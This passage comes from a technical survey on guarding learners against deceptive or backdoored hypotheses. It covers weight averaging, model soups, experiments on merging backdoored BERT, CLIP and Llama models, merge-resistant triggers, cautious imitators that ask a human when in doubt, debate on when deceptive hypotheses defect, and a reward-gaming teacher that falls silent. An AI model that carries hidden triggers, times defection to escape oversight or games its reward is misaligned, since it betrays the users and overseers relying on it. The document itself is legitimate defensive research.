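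To measure how often deception arises without being planted in the training data, researchers would have to leave the correct behaviour on some inputs undetermined by that data, train many networks and count how many behave badly on those inputs. If none of 100 independent runs did, the true rate for that recipe would be below 3% with 95% confidence, but only on the inputs tested. Planting a backdoor would not measure this rate well, because every run would see the same examples of the trigger and most would probably learn it whatever their seed. That experiment would be useful for testing whether an ensemble is robust to poisoned data.

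Kosoy proposed searching for disagreement directly instead of relying on random seeds to produce it. For each prediction, the developer would train another network to fit the same data but give the opposite answer, then compare the two networks' training times or the sizes of their weights. If the second network trained almost as quickly, or its weights were almost as small, the data would leave the answer in doubt.

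This could reveal alternatives that an ensemble of ordinary runs would almost never contain. But a large network can usually fit its training data together with an arbitrary answer to one new question, so finding an alternative is little evidence that it is plausible. The method works only if training time or weight size reflects how plausible a hypothesis is. Kosoy presented it as one of several speculative ideas. Training a new network for every prediction would also take far more compute than running an ensemble.

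## Averaging weights instead of predictions

Weight averaging combines several networks into one of the same size by averaging their parameters, so only one network has to be run. On ordinary data, the averaged network often predicts about as well as an ensemble if the original networks are close together in parameter space. But it is a single hypothesis, so it has no regret bound against the original networks, and it tends to keep any hidden behaviour they share.

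Let $g(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. For $K$ networks, the ensemble and the merged network output

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(x;\theta_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g\Bigl(x;\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\Bigr).$$

Averaging the weights would give the same output as averaging the predictions if the output were a linear function of the parameters. In a neural network it isn't, because the parameters of one layer multiply the results of the layer before.

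### Two equivalent networks whose average is useless

Consider a network with two hidden units,

$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(b_1x)+a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(b_2x),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $(a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2)=(1,1,-1,-1)$, it computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)=x$. With $(-1,-1,1,1)$, it computes $-\mathrm{relu}(-x)+\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which is also $x$. The second network is the first with its hidden units swapped. An ensemble of the two outputs $x$, but their average parameters are all zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

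Points between the two networks also fail. The output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the first to the second is $(1-2\alpha)^2x$, which is already down to a quarter of the right value at $\alpha = 1/4$. The loss is zero at both ends and peaks in the middle.

A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one. Two networks can end up different even if they start from the same random parameters. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Frankle and colleagues (2020) in which such pairs saw the ImageNet photographs in different orders. Averaging the parameters of a pair gave accuracy no better than chance, but it caused no drop in accuracy if the two networks had shared the first part of their training.

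A failure of this kind also breaks the dominance inequality. Suppose two language models each give the correct word a probability of 0.99, but the merged model's scores are zero for all 50,000 words in its vocabulary. The merged model gives every word the same probability and loses 10.8 nats. An ensemble of two can lose at most 0.69 nats more than its better member on any step.

### Why averaging works for nearby networks

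Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, explain with a Taylor expansion why the two kinds of average nearly agree when the networks are close together. Fix an input and let $f(\theta)$ be the probability that the network gives to one class. Write $\bar\theta$ for the average parameters and $\Delta_k=\theta_k-\bar\theta$ for each network's deviation from them. Then

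$$f(\theta_k)=f(\bar\theta)+\nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\Delta_k+O(\|\Delta_k\|^2),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of $f$ in each parameter. The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes when we average over the networks:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(\theta_k)-f(\bar\theta)=O(\Delta^2),\qquad \Delta=\max_k\|\Delta_k\|.$$

Halving the distances between the networks' weights roughly halves the differences between their predictions, but cuts the difference between the ensemble's predictions and the merged network's to about a quarter.

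Suppose two copies of the two-unit network differ only in the first unit, where one has $a_1=b_1=1.1$ and the other has $a_1=b_1=0.9$. For positive $x$, the copies output $1.21x$ and $0.81x$, the ensemble outputs $1.01x$, and the merged network outputs $x$. The copies' outputs differ by $0.40x$, but the ensemble and the merged network differ by only $0.01x$. If $a_1$ and $b_1$ are instead both 2 in one copy and both 0 in the other, the ensemble outputs $2x$ and the merged network still outputs $x$.

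To check the argument, Izmailov and colleagues collected several networks from a single training run on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The merged network and the ensemble chose the same class for 95.3% of test images, compared with at most 87.3% for consecutive networks. The average distance between predicted probabilities was 0.079 for the merged network and the ensemble, and 0.126 for consecutive networks. The merged network is therefore a fairly good substitute for the ensemble.

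The neglected term depends on how sharply the output for a given input curves as the parameters change. Averaging weights and averaging predictions may therefore give similar results on ordinary photographs but still differ on a trigger, where a small change in the parameters might switch the output from right to wrong.

### Averaging along one training run

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging an optimizer's successive steps to Ruppert (1988) and Polyak (1990). Izmailov and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2018 as stochastic weight averaging (SWA). In most of their experiments on small photographs, they trained a network normally for about 75% of the usual time, then continued with a fairly high, constant learning rate (the size of each training step) so that SGD kept moving around a region of low loss. They saved the parameters after every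 pass through the data and averaged the saved copies.

The saved networks tend to lie near the edge of the region, and their average lies closer to the centre. The average can also be much more accurate than the individual networks. In one run with a constant learning rate, it reached 81.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with about 65% for the individual networks.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared SWA with ensembles of 6 to 12 networks that took as long to train as SWA. For three architectures, SWA was between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 and about 0.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. But the networks in each ensemble came from one training run, so this comparison doesn't show that SWA can replace an ensemble of networks from separate random starts.

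These results are old and come from small image classifiers, but *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* describes a later version of the method that averages only the most recent copies of the weights and speeds up training on image and language tasks. The paper suggests that averaging reduces noise and may act like a lower learning rate. If so, the average estimates one solution more precisely and doesn't combine rival solutions.

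### Drawing networks from around the average

SWA-Gaussian, or SWAG, restores some of the variety that averaging removes. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, record how the parameters vary during the SWA phase as well as their average. They then fit a bell-shaped distribution,

$$\mathcal N\bigl(\bar\theta,\ \tfrac12(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})\bigr).$$

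The first matrix holds each parameter's variance, and the second describes how parameters vary together over the last few passes through the data. To predict, the learner draws several networks from this distribution, typically 30 in these experiments, and averages their predictions. SWAG is therefore an ensemble when it predicts, and dominance holds among the networks it has drawn.

On CIFAR-100, SWAG had a log loss of 0.660 nats per image, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG took about a fifth as much training as the ensemble of five, but its 30 draws need six times as many network evaluations per prediction. Combining three separate SWAG runs reduced the loss to 0.618, which suggests that separate runs add some variety that the region around one solution lacks.

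SWAG also slightly improved a small language model of that period. On a collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word) fell from 65.0 with SWA to 64.1 with SWAG, a reduction in log loss of about 0.014 nats per word.

SWAG takes all its draws from around one solution. Maddox and colleagues found the posterior close to bell-shaped in the few directions SGD had explored, but they expect SWAG to underestimate the variation in most other directions. If training has settled near a deceptive network and the honest ones lie elsewhere, 30 draws are very unlikely to include an honest one.

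### Model soups

Wortsman and colleagues extended weight averaging to separate runs that share a starting point. They took a network already trained on a large dataset and fine-tuned it many times on a specific task, with different learning rates, random seeds and other settings. A uniform soup averages the parameters of all the fine-tuned networks. To make a greedy soup, they tried adding the networks one at a time, from most to least accurate on held-out data, and kept each one only if it didn't lower the soup's accuracy.

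In one experiment, they fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, and the greedy soup kept five of the networks. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on five variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and photographs from unusual angles.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
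| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The soups were slightly less accurate than the ensembles on normal images and at least as accurate on shifted ones. A larger image model gave a similar result, with the greedy soup reaching 85.0% accuracy on shifted images and the greedy ensemble 84.3%. On four text classification tasks, the soups' gains over the best single network were smaller, at 0 to 1.4 points, and Wortsman and colleagues called those experiments preliminary.

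They also derived an approximate formula for the difference in log loss between a soup and an ensemble. For two networks with equal shares, it is

$$L_{\text{soup}}-L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac18\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbf E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta f)\bigr]\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line between the two networks, $\Delta f$ is the difference between their logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities), and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that calibrates the soup. The variance is over answers drawn from the soup's forecast. The first term favours the soup if the loss curves upwards along the line, as it does inside a bowl. The second term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the networks are similar or the soup is confident.

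The ensembles in this comparison average logits instead of probabilities, so they lack the dominance inequality too. Suppose one network gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.9 and another gives it one in a million. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct answer 0.45, but averaging the logits gives it only about 0.003. An ensemble that does well in the soup experiments therefore need not have the posterior average's protection.

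Soups also did not improve calibration the way ensembles do. This matters for safety because an ensemble's forecast becomes less certain when its members disagree, which can serve as a warning. A soup makes a single forecast, which may still be confident where its members would have disagreed.

### One hypothesis again

A merged network no longer contains its members as separate hypotheses, so, as with a single draw, there is nothing for Bayes' rule to reweight after an error. The developer could keep the original networks and reweight those, but using them would take as much computation as an ensemble.

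For a single draw, the chance of getting a dangerous network is the total weight of the dangerous hypotheses. This doesn't hold for a merged network, because averaging parameters can remove a behaviour that one member has or create one that no member has. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which merging several apparently harmless models produces a model with a hidden trigger. Averaging probabilities can't have this effect on a single prediction, because the average never gives a harmful output more probability than the highest that any member gives it.

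For fine-tuned networks with a common base, we can write the merged parameters as

$$\bar\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the change that the $k$-th fine-tuning run made. Merging shrinks a change that only one run made to $1/K$ of its size. It does nothing to $\theta_{\text{base}}$, so a hidden behaviour in the base model remains unless the fine-tuning itself removed it. The linear approximation gives the same answer for any nearby networks. If all of them output the wrong symbol after a trigger, the merged network very probably does too. Weight averaging works best among networks with a common origin, and these are the networks most likely to share a fault.

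In a simple model, whether weight averaging removes one network's hidden behaviour depends on how strong the behaviour is and how many clean networks are included. Suppose clean networks favour the correct symbol after a trigger by 5 in log-odds, one network's hidden behaviour lowers its own log-odds by 15, and log-odds change linearly with the parameters. Merging that network with one clean network gives log-odds of $5-7.5=-2.5$, so the correct symbol has a probability of 0.08. With nine clean networks, the log-odds are $5-1.5=3.5$ and the probability is 0.97. But if the hidden behaviour lowers the log-odds by 100, merging with nine clean networks gives $-5$, for a probability below 0.01. Averaging the ten networks' probabilities instead would give the correct symbol at least 0.89 in both cases, because each network has a weight of only one tenth.

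### Merging a network that has a hidden trigger

The nearest direct evidence comes from networks in which researchers planted a trigger. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, fine-tuned the text model BERT on data in which 20% of the examples taught it to give a chosen wrong label whenever a trigger appeared. For each dataset, they made five such models, each with a different kind of trigger, and averaged their parameters together with those of one clean model. The table shows how often the triggers produced the chosen label, averaged over the five kinds.

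| Task | Before merging | After merging | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

A clean model also sometimes gives the chosen label by mistake, so the last column is roughly the lowest rate one could expect. By that standard, merging removed most of the planted behaviour. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed. For Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the same method reduced the average rate on the sentiment task from about 95% to 17%.

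The clean model wasn't essential, since the average rate still fell to about 26% when Arora and colleagues merged only the five triggered models for the sentiment task. Each trigger was in only one of the five models, so the other four diluted it. This is encouraging if separate training runs produce deceptive networks with different triggers, but averaging doesn't help if the networks share a trigger.

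*Lethe* (2025) describes a related defence, which mixes the parameters of a triggered model with those of the clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. This defence also requires a base model free of the behaviour.

### When the behaviour survives

Merging with a single clean model often left much of the behaviour in place. On the sentiment task, triggers still worked about 51% of the time on average after merging with one clean model trained on the same data. When the clean model was trained on a different set of film reviews, one kind of trigger worked 99.5% of the time, compared with 100% before merging. Adding clean models trained on two further datasets reduced this to 13.1%. Training length also mattered. When a triggered model had trained for nine passes through the data and its clean partner for only three, the rate after merging was 67.3%. Arora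 and colleagues got more consistent results when they merged all six models, even if the models had trained for different lengths of time.

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases with CLIP-based image models. They merged one triggered model with nine clean ones fine-tuned for the same task and measured how often the trigger worked in the merged model. An ordinary trigger worked about 0.2% of the time on one dataset and 0.3% on another. On the same two datasets, a trigger designed to survive merging worked 27% and 84% of the time, and a strengthened version worked 97% and 99.99% of the time. The merged models were as accurate on normal images as merged models with no triggered member, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the trigger.

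Pawlak and colleagues trace the resistant triggers to weaknesses already in the shared base model. These triggers worked even on a merger of only clean models, where the ordinary ones had no effect. This fits the formula for the merged parameters, since averaging leaves the base unchanged. Their proposed defence, which subtracts an estimate of the hidden change from the parameters, reduced the 84% rate to about 66% but left the strengthened version on that dataset above 99.8%.

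All these experiments use triggers that the researchers planted and could therefore test. A developer who merges networks to remove an unknown trigger can't measure whether the merge worked. The experiments also don't show how averaging would affect a deceptive behaviour that arose during ordinary training. Such a behaviour might depend on one fragile change that averaging removes, or on features that every run inherits from the base model.

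In one test of weight averaging, the averaged reward models shared a fault. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) explains that weight-averaged reward models (WARM) were proposed to make reward-model ensembles more efficient, reliable and robust. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other kinds of reward model in a setting where all three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones. As a language model trained against these scores, its share of biased answers rose in all three cases, and much faster with WARM than with the other two. The averaged models had started from the same initial model and differed only in their training settings, so averaging did little to offset their shared bias.

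## Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

The average can still be wrong at a critical step. A learner can avoid this by acting only when every plausible hypothesis allows the action, and asking a person otherwise. If one of these hypotheses is honest, deceptive ones can make the learner ask for help, but they can't make it do anything the honest one rules out. This method requires running many hypotheses at once, and the number of questions can grow in proportion to $1/w$ instead of $\ln(1/w)$. How to assemble the right set of hypotheses from real neural networks is an open question.

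### An imitator that asks when in doubt

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. Each hypothesis is a possible demonstrator, which assigns probabilities to actions given everything that has happened. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps the $n$-th one, $h_n$, if
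$$w_t(h_n)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w_t(h_m).$$
A smaller threshold $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses.
2. It takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in this set $S_t$ gives it, $q_t(a)=\min_{h\in S_t}h(a\mid\text{past})$.
3. If the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, $\theta_t=1-\sum_a q_t(a)$, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.
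4. It updates the weights only if the demonstrator chose, so it never treats its own actions as evidence.

In the reverse case of the running example, honest hypotheses hold 1% of the weight and deceptive ones hold 99%. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and each group is a single hypothesis. Both are in the set when the trigger appears. The lowest probability for the correct symbol is 0.001, and the lowest for the wrong symbol is 0, so the imitator asks with probability 0.999 and cannot output the wrong symbol. After two answers, the deceptive weight falls below the threshold and the imitator acts alone again. The posterior average gets the first step wrong. If the deceptive hypotheses start with only 1%, the imitator still asks once, although the average would have been right without help.

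### Keeping the true hypothesis in the set

This protection lasts only while the true hypothesis, the one that matches the demonstrator, stays in the set. If its prior weight is $w$, it never leaves with probability at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The true hypothesis $\mu$ leaves the set only if its posterior weight falls below $\alpha$. Each time the demonstrator takes an action $x$, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse of that weight by $\xi(x)/\mu(x)$, where $\xi$ is the average over hypotheses. The expected value of this factor under $\mu$ is at most $\sum_x\xi(x)=1$, so the inverse weight never rises in expectation. Because it is also positive and starts at $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of $\mu$, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, the true hypothesis has at most a 0.1% chance of ever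 leaving the set.

The developer therefore has to guess $w$ to choose $\alpha$, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do so. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* worked out what happens if $\alpha$ is too large. Suppose ten billion equally weighted hypotheses all predict the demonstrator correctly until a moment when all but the true one predict an action that would kill the demonstrator. With $\alpha$ at 1/10,000, the set holds 10,000 hypotheses and almost certainly omits the true one, so the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking. Its later questions get no answer, and it learns from the silence that the demonstrator's policy was to do nothing. With $\alpha$ below one in ten billion, every hypothesis stays in the set and the imitator asks.

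### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking the demonstrator adds at most $\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's probability. Each action is therefore at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. Because $\theta_t$ is at most 1, a bad sequence of events over ten steps becomes at most $2^{10}$ (about a thousand) times as likely. This assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

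Over a long run, a factor of two per step would be useless, so Cohen and colleagues prove that questions become rarer. With $A$ possible actions,

$$\mathbf E\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\;\le\;s,\qquad s=\frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

This permits infinitely many questions, but their frequency must fall to zero. The expected number over $T$ steps is at most $s^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Their main theorem concerns a bad event that would happen within $T$ steps with probability $p$ if the demonstrator acted the whole time. Leaving out a smaller term in the denominator, the probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true hypothesis always in the set, is at most about

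$$\frac{T^2s}{\bigl(\ln\frac{T^2s}{27p}\bigr)^3}.$$

This bound goes to zero as $p$ does. Unlike Hutter's loss bound for the average, it doesn't require a limit on how bad the event can be, which is an advantage if a single error can be catastrophic.

The bound is very weak, however. With two actions, $w=0.01$, $\alpha=0.0001$ and a thousand steps, it falls below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $e^{-17{,}000{,}000}$. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, $s$ grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. In the online discussion, Cohen gave a 75% probability that the problem lies in the proof technique and not the algorithm.

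Their simulation of the travel agency suggests that he may be right, at least for simple cases. Each of three clients wants restaurants with some mix of four features, and the employee includes each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits if the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked about 487 questions on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation on about 12,000 of those steps, so the employee had to handle about 4% of the requests. Since $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, the theorem's bound would hold even if the imitator asked a question on every step.

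After 1,000 steps, the hypothesis with the most weight assigned a probability of 0.222 to a particular combination of features for the second client. Other hypotheses in the set assigned it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444. The imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.111, which is half the probability assigned by the hypothesis with the most weight.

### How many questions deceptive hypotheses can force

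Paul Christiano described a harder case in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A learner has $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, one of them correct, and faces $N$ decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, the same catastrophic action is best according to all $N-1$ bad hypotheses. On each of the others, the correct action would be catastrophic according to only one bad hypothesis.

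The learner therefore sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others every time, and that one might be correct. Christiano concluded that the learner must ask for help on all $N$ decisions. Cohen pointed out that the answers rule out some hypotheses, but he accepted the conclusion. With 100 hypotheses, the learner asks between 1 and 99 questions, depending on when the common error comes, and about 50 on average. The average is still proportional to $N$, or to $1/w$. A majority vote requires no questions, but it makes the catastrophic choice in almost every ordering.

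Christiano thought that the correct hypothesis might have a prior weight $w$ below $2^{-10^{14}}$, in which case a number of questions proportional to $1/w$ would be impractically many. Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things. If the demonstrator's first action refutes half of them, the weight of the truth roughly doubles, so the early stage takes a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of $1/w$. After that, the main rivals are hypotheses that deliberately imitate the truth, and the relevant quantity is the ratio of deceptive to honest weight.

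Vanessa Kosoy's simpler algorithm makes this dependence explicit. It assumes that hypotheses are deterministic, that there are two actions, 0 and 1, and that the developer knows two quantities:

- $\delta$ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The learner discards every hypothesis with less weight than this.
- $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses.

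Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that recommend 0 and 1. The learner outputs 0 if $p_0>p_1+\epsilon$ or $p_1=0$, outputs 1 if $p_1>p_0+\epsilon$ or $p_0=0$, and otherwise asks. If $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$ by more than $\epsilon$, removing all the malign hypotheses could not change which action has more weight. The learner therefore acts only when a vote among the harmless hypotheses would choose the same action.

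The learner asks only if the two sides differ by at most $\epsilon$. While the surviving weight is much larger than $\epsilon$, the sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of it. This takes about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ questions. After that, at most about $\epsilon/\delta$ hypotheses survive, and each answer removes at least one. The total is of order

$$\log\frac1\epsilon+\frac\epsilon\delta.$$

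With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the first stage takes about ten questions and the second takes on the order of a hundred. In Christiano's example, $\epsilon/\delta$ is $N-1$, which matches the count above.

The algorithm asks less often than the minimum rule because it can act even when a hypothesis with little weight disagrees. In the running example, with $\epsilon=0.01$ and 99% honest weight, it acts correctly after the trigger without asking. But it relies on a correct value for $\epsilon$, and on any vote among harmless hypotheses being safe. Another comment in the discussion questions a related assumption, because actions that each come from a different harmless hypothesis can be dangerous in sequence. Christiano accepted the count for deterministic demonstrators and expected something like $\epsilon^2/\delta^2$ for noisy ones, where deception can consist of small shifts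 in probability.

### Could the ratio be $2^{100}$?

Christiano gave a significant probability to $\epsilon/\delta$ being $2^{100}$ or more. At one question per second, $2^{100}$ questions would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest hypothesis is simpler than the deceptive one. A deceptive hypothesis has to compute the true prediction and also determine when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter program. Christiano objected that a part isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, and a compact deceptive reasoner might reconstruct a model of a human that would take many more bits to write out directly. He added that if Cohen's argument worked, one could use the simplest hypothesis without an algorithm to guard against deception. Cohen agreed, and said he worked on the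 problem in case his argument was wrong.

Cohen also argued that a high ratio doesn't always mean many questions. If one deceptive hypothesis has a trillion times the weight of the truth, a single question is still enough to expose it. The number of questions is large only if many hypotheses defect separately. Christiano answered that if one deceptive hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, then about $2^{100}$ deceptive hypotheses are also shorter than the honest one, because the first can be padded with meaningless bits.

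The two then disagreed about when these hypotheses would defect. Suppose the developer will answer a billion questions and two billion deceptive hypotheses remain. Christiano argued that the learner must ask with probability at most one half at some of the two billion best opportunities for harm, and that a competent deceptive hypothesis would defect there. Cohen replied that the learner doesn't choose in advance when to ask, because the defection creates the disagreement that triggers a question. Cohen is right as long as the honest hypothesis stays in the set and someone answers every question. Once the developer stops answering or raises $\alpha$ to save effort, the remaining deceptive hypotheses can succeed.

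The number of questions needed depends on when the deceptive hypotheses defect. If half of those remaining defect together each time, about 100 questions reduce a ratio of $2^{100}$ to one. If they defect one at a time, it takes about $10^{30}$ questions. Neither Christiano nor Cohen had measurements to show which case is closer to reality.

### Optimizing while staying close to an average

Averaging causes a further problem when another system optimizes against it. Developers often train a language model to earn high reward while penalizing it for moving away from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ from the optimized policy $\pi$ to the base policy $\beta$, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that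 this penalty may not prevent behaviour that the imitated humans would never engage in.

Suppose a trusted human never takes some harmful action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is good by the standard of the regret bound, because it loses only 0.01 nats per step. But an optimizer that takes the harmful action every time has a KL divergence from the imitator of only $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, per step, even though its divergence from the human is infinite.

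If the imitator is a posterior average, the total divergence penalty for following a deceptive hypothesis $d$ may stay bounded. By mixture dominance, a policy that copies $d$ has a total divergence from the average of at most $\ln(1/w(d))$ nats, however long it runs. The same inequality limits the average's loss against an honest hypothesis.

The main theorem of the 2024 paper applies this to an average over all computer programs. Every program in the average has a variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, then pursues as much reward as possible. If the variant needs $\Delta$ extra bits, these variants hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight, and no data from before the event can reduce this fraction. After the event, an optimizer can pursue nearly maximal reward for a total penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 100, this limit is 69 nats, or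 0.00007 nats per step over a million steps.

More training data helps very little. It rules out familiar events as triggers, but simple new events will keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral acting as a teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, and each conversation had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for divergence from the base model. The trained teacher often said nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. Further silence used little of the budget because, after those first few, the base model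 gave it a high probability. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make typical a behaviour that the base model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence.

A separate language model rated the original Mixtral's transcripts above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher's 85%. Making conversations longer with the same total KL budget didn't reduce the share of empty replies. The experiment shows that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour within a small KL budget. It doesn't show the catastrophic strategies in the theorem, and Mixtral is not an explicit posterior average.

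Cohen and colleagues propose to measure the divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. While the true hypothesis $\mu$ is in the set, the lowest probability $q$ never exceeds $\mu$'s, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathbf E_{\pi}\ln\frac{\pi}{q}\;\ge\;\mathbf E_{\pi}\ln\frac{\pi}{\mu}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy that satisfies a limit relative to $q$ also satisfies it relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, then $q$ gives it probability zero and the penalty is infinite. However, there may be no policy close to $q$, since the hypotheses may have no action in common. The optimizer must therefore be allowed to stop and ask. The constraint also limits how far the system can surpass the people it imitates.

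### The cost with real networks

The minimum rule can require running a huge number of networks. The $n$-th ranked hypothesis stays in the set only if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of the top $n$ hypotheses. Each of those $n$ weights is at least as large as its own, so the set holds at most $1/\alpha$ hypotheses. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, each prediction could require running a billion networks. The simulated travel agency avoided this because its hypotheses split into 12 separate features.

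Repeated training might not produce the right networks, and Hubinger thought it would be very difficult to use local search to draw independent samples from the best models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one when catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

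An ensemble that acts only when all its members agree needs only one honest member, fewer than a majority vote needs. For 11 independent networks that are each deceptive with probability 0.1, requiring agreement lowers the chance of failure from 0.03% to one in a hundred billion. But it does little about errors that the networks share. If all the runs turn out alike 10% of the time, the chance of failure is about 1% under either rule.

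Asking the demonstrator when networks disagree has some practical precedent. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments by Menda and colleagues (2019) in which a learner returned control to the demonstrator if an ensemble of imitators disagreed too much, which made the learner more robust. The environments restarted after a failure, so the experiments didn't test the case where one mistake is final.

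A language model that followed this rule would probably ask for help too often. Suppose we take the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives each possible next word, and these add up to 0.99 at every step. The model then has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-word answer without asking for help. If they add up to 0.9, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. Networks that aren't deceptive can disagree this much because there are many good ways to phrase a sentence.

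Asking can also be dangerous. Christiano worried that all the honest systems might block at once when something unprecedented happens and nobody has time to answer them. Kosoy replied that one could start with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world more safely, instead of immediately giving such systems control of trillions of robots. That would reduce the danger, but it restricts the method to work that can wait. Even then, the rule checks only the hypotheses' outputs, so, as another commenter noted, it doesn't protect against a hypothesis that does harm through the physical side effects of running it.

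### Tests of a related rule

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed and tested a similar rule for whole answers. It takes $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are assumed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the }s\text{ lowest probabilities the models give it}}{\text{average of all }k\text{ probabilities}}.$$

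If the algorithm rejects an answer, it tries again, and it abstains after $R$ failed rounds. With $s=1$ and $R=1$, its probability of outputting an answer is the lowest probability that any model gives that answer. This is Cohen's rule, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking a question. A larger $s$ makes it harder for one bad model to block every answer.

In each round, the chance of outputting a given answer is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the safe models. The risk of a harmful answer is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If that average is one in a million and $R$ is 4, the limit is four in a million per prompt. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ models for it to work. The limit on risk doesn't depend on feedback, but it applies to each prompt separately,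 so the total risk grows with use.

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on an image generator with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. With $s=2$, the consensus rule never returned an unsafe image.

| Rounds allowed | Abstention observed | Abstention predicted by the formula |
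|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
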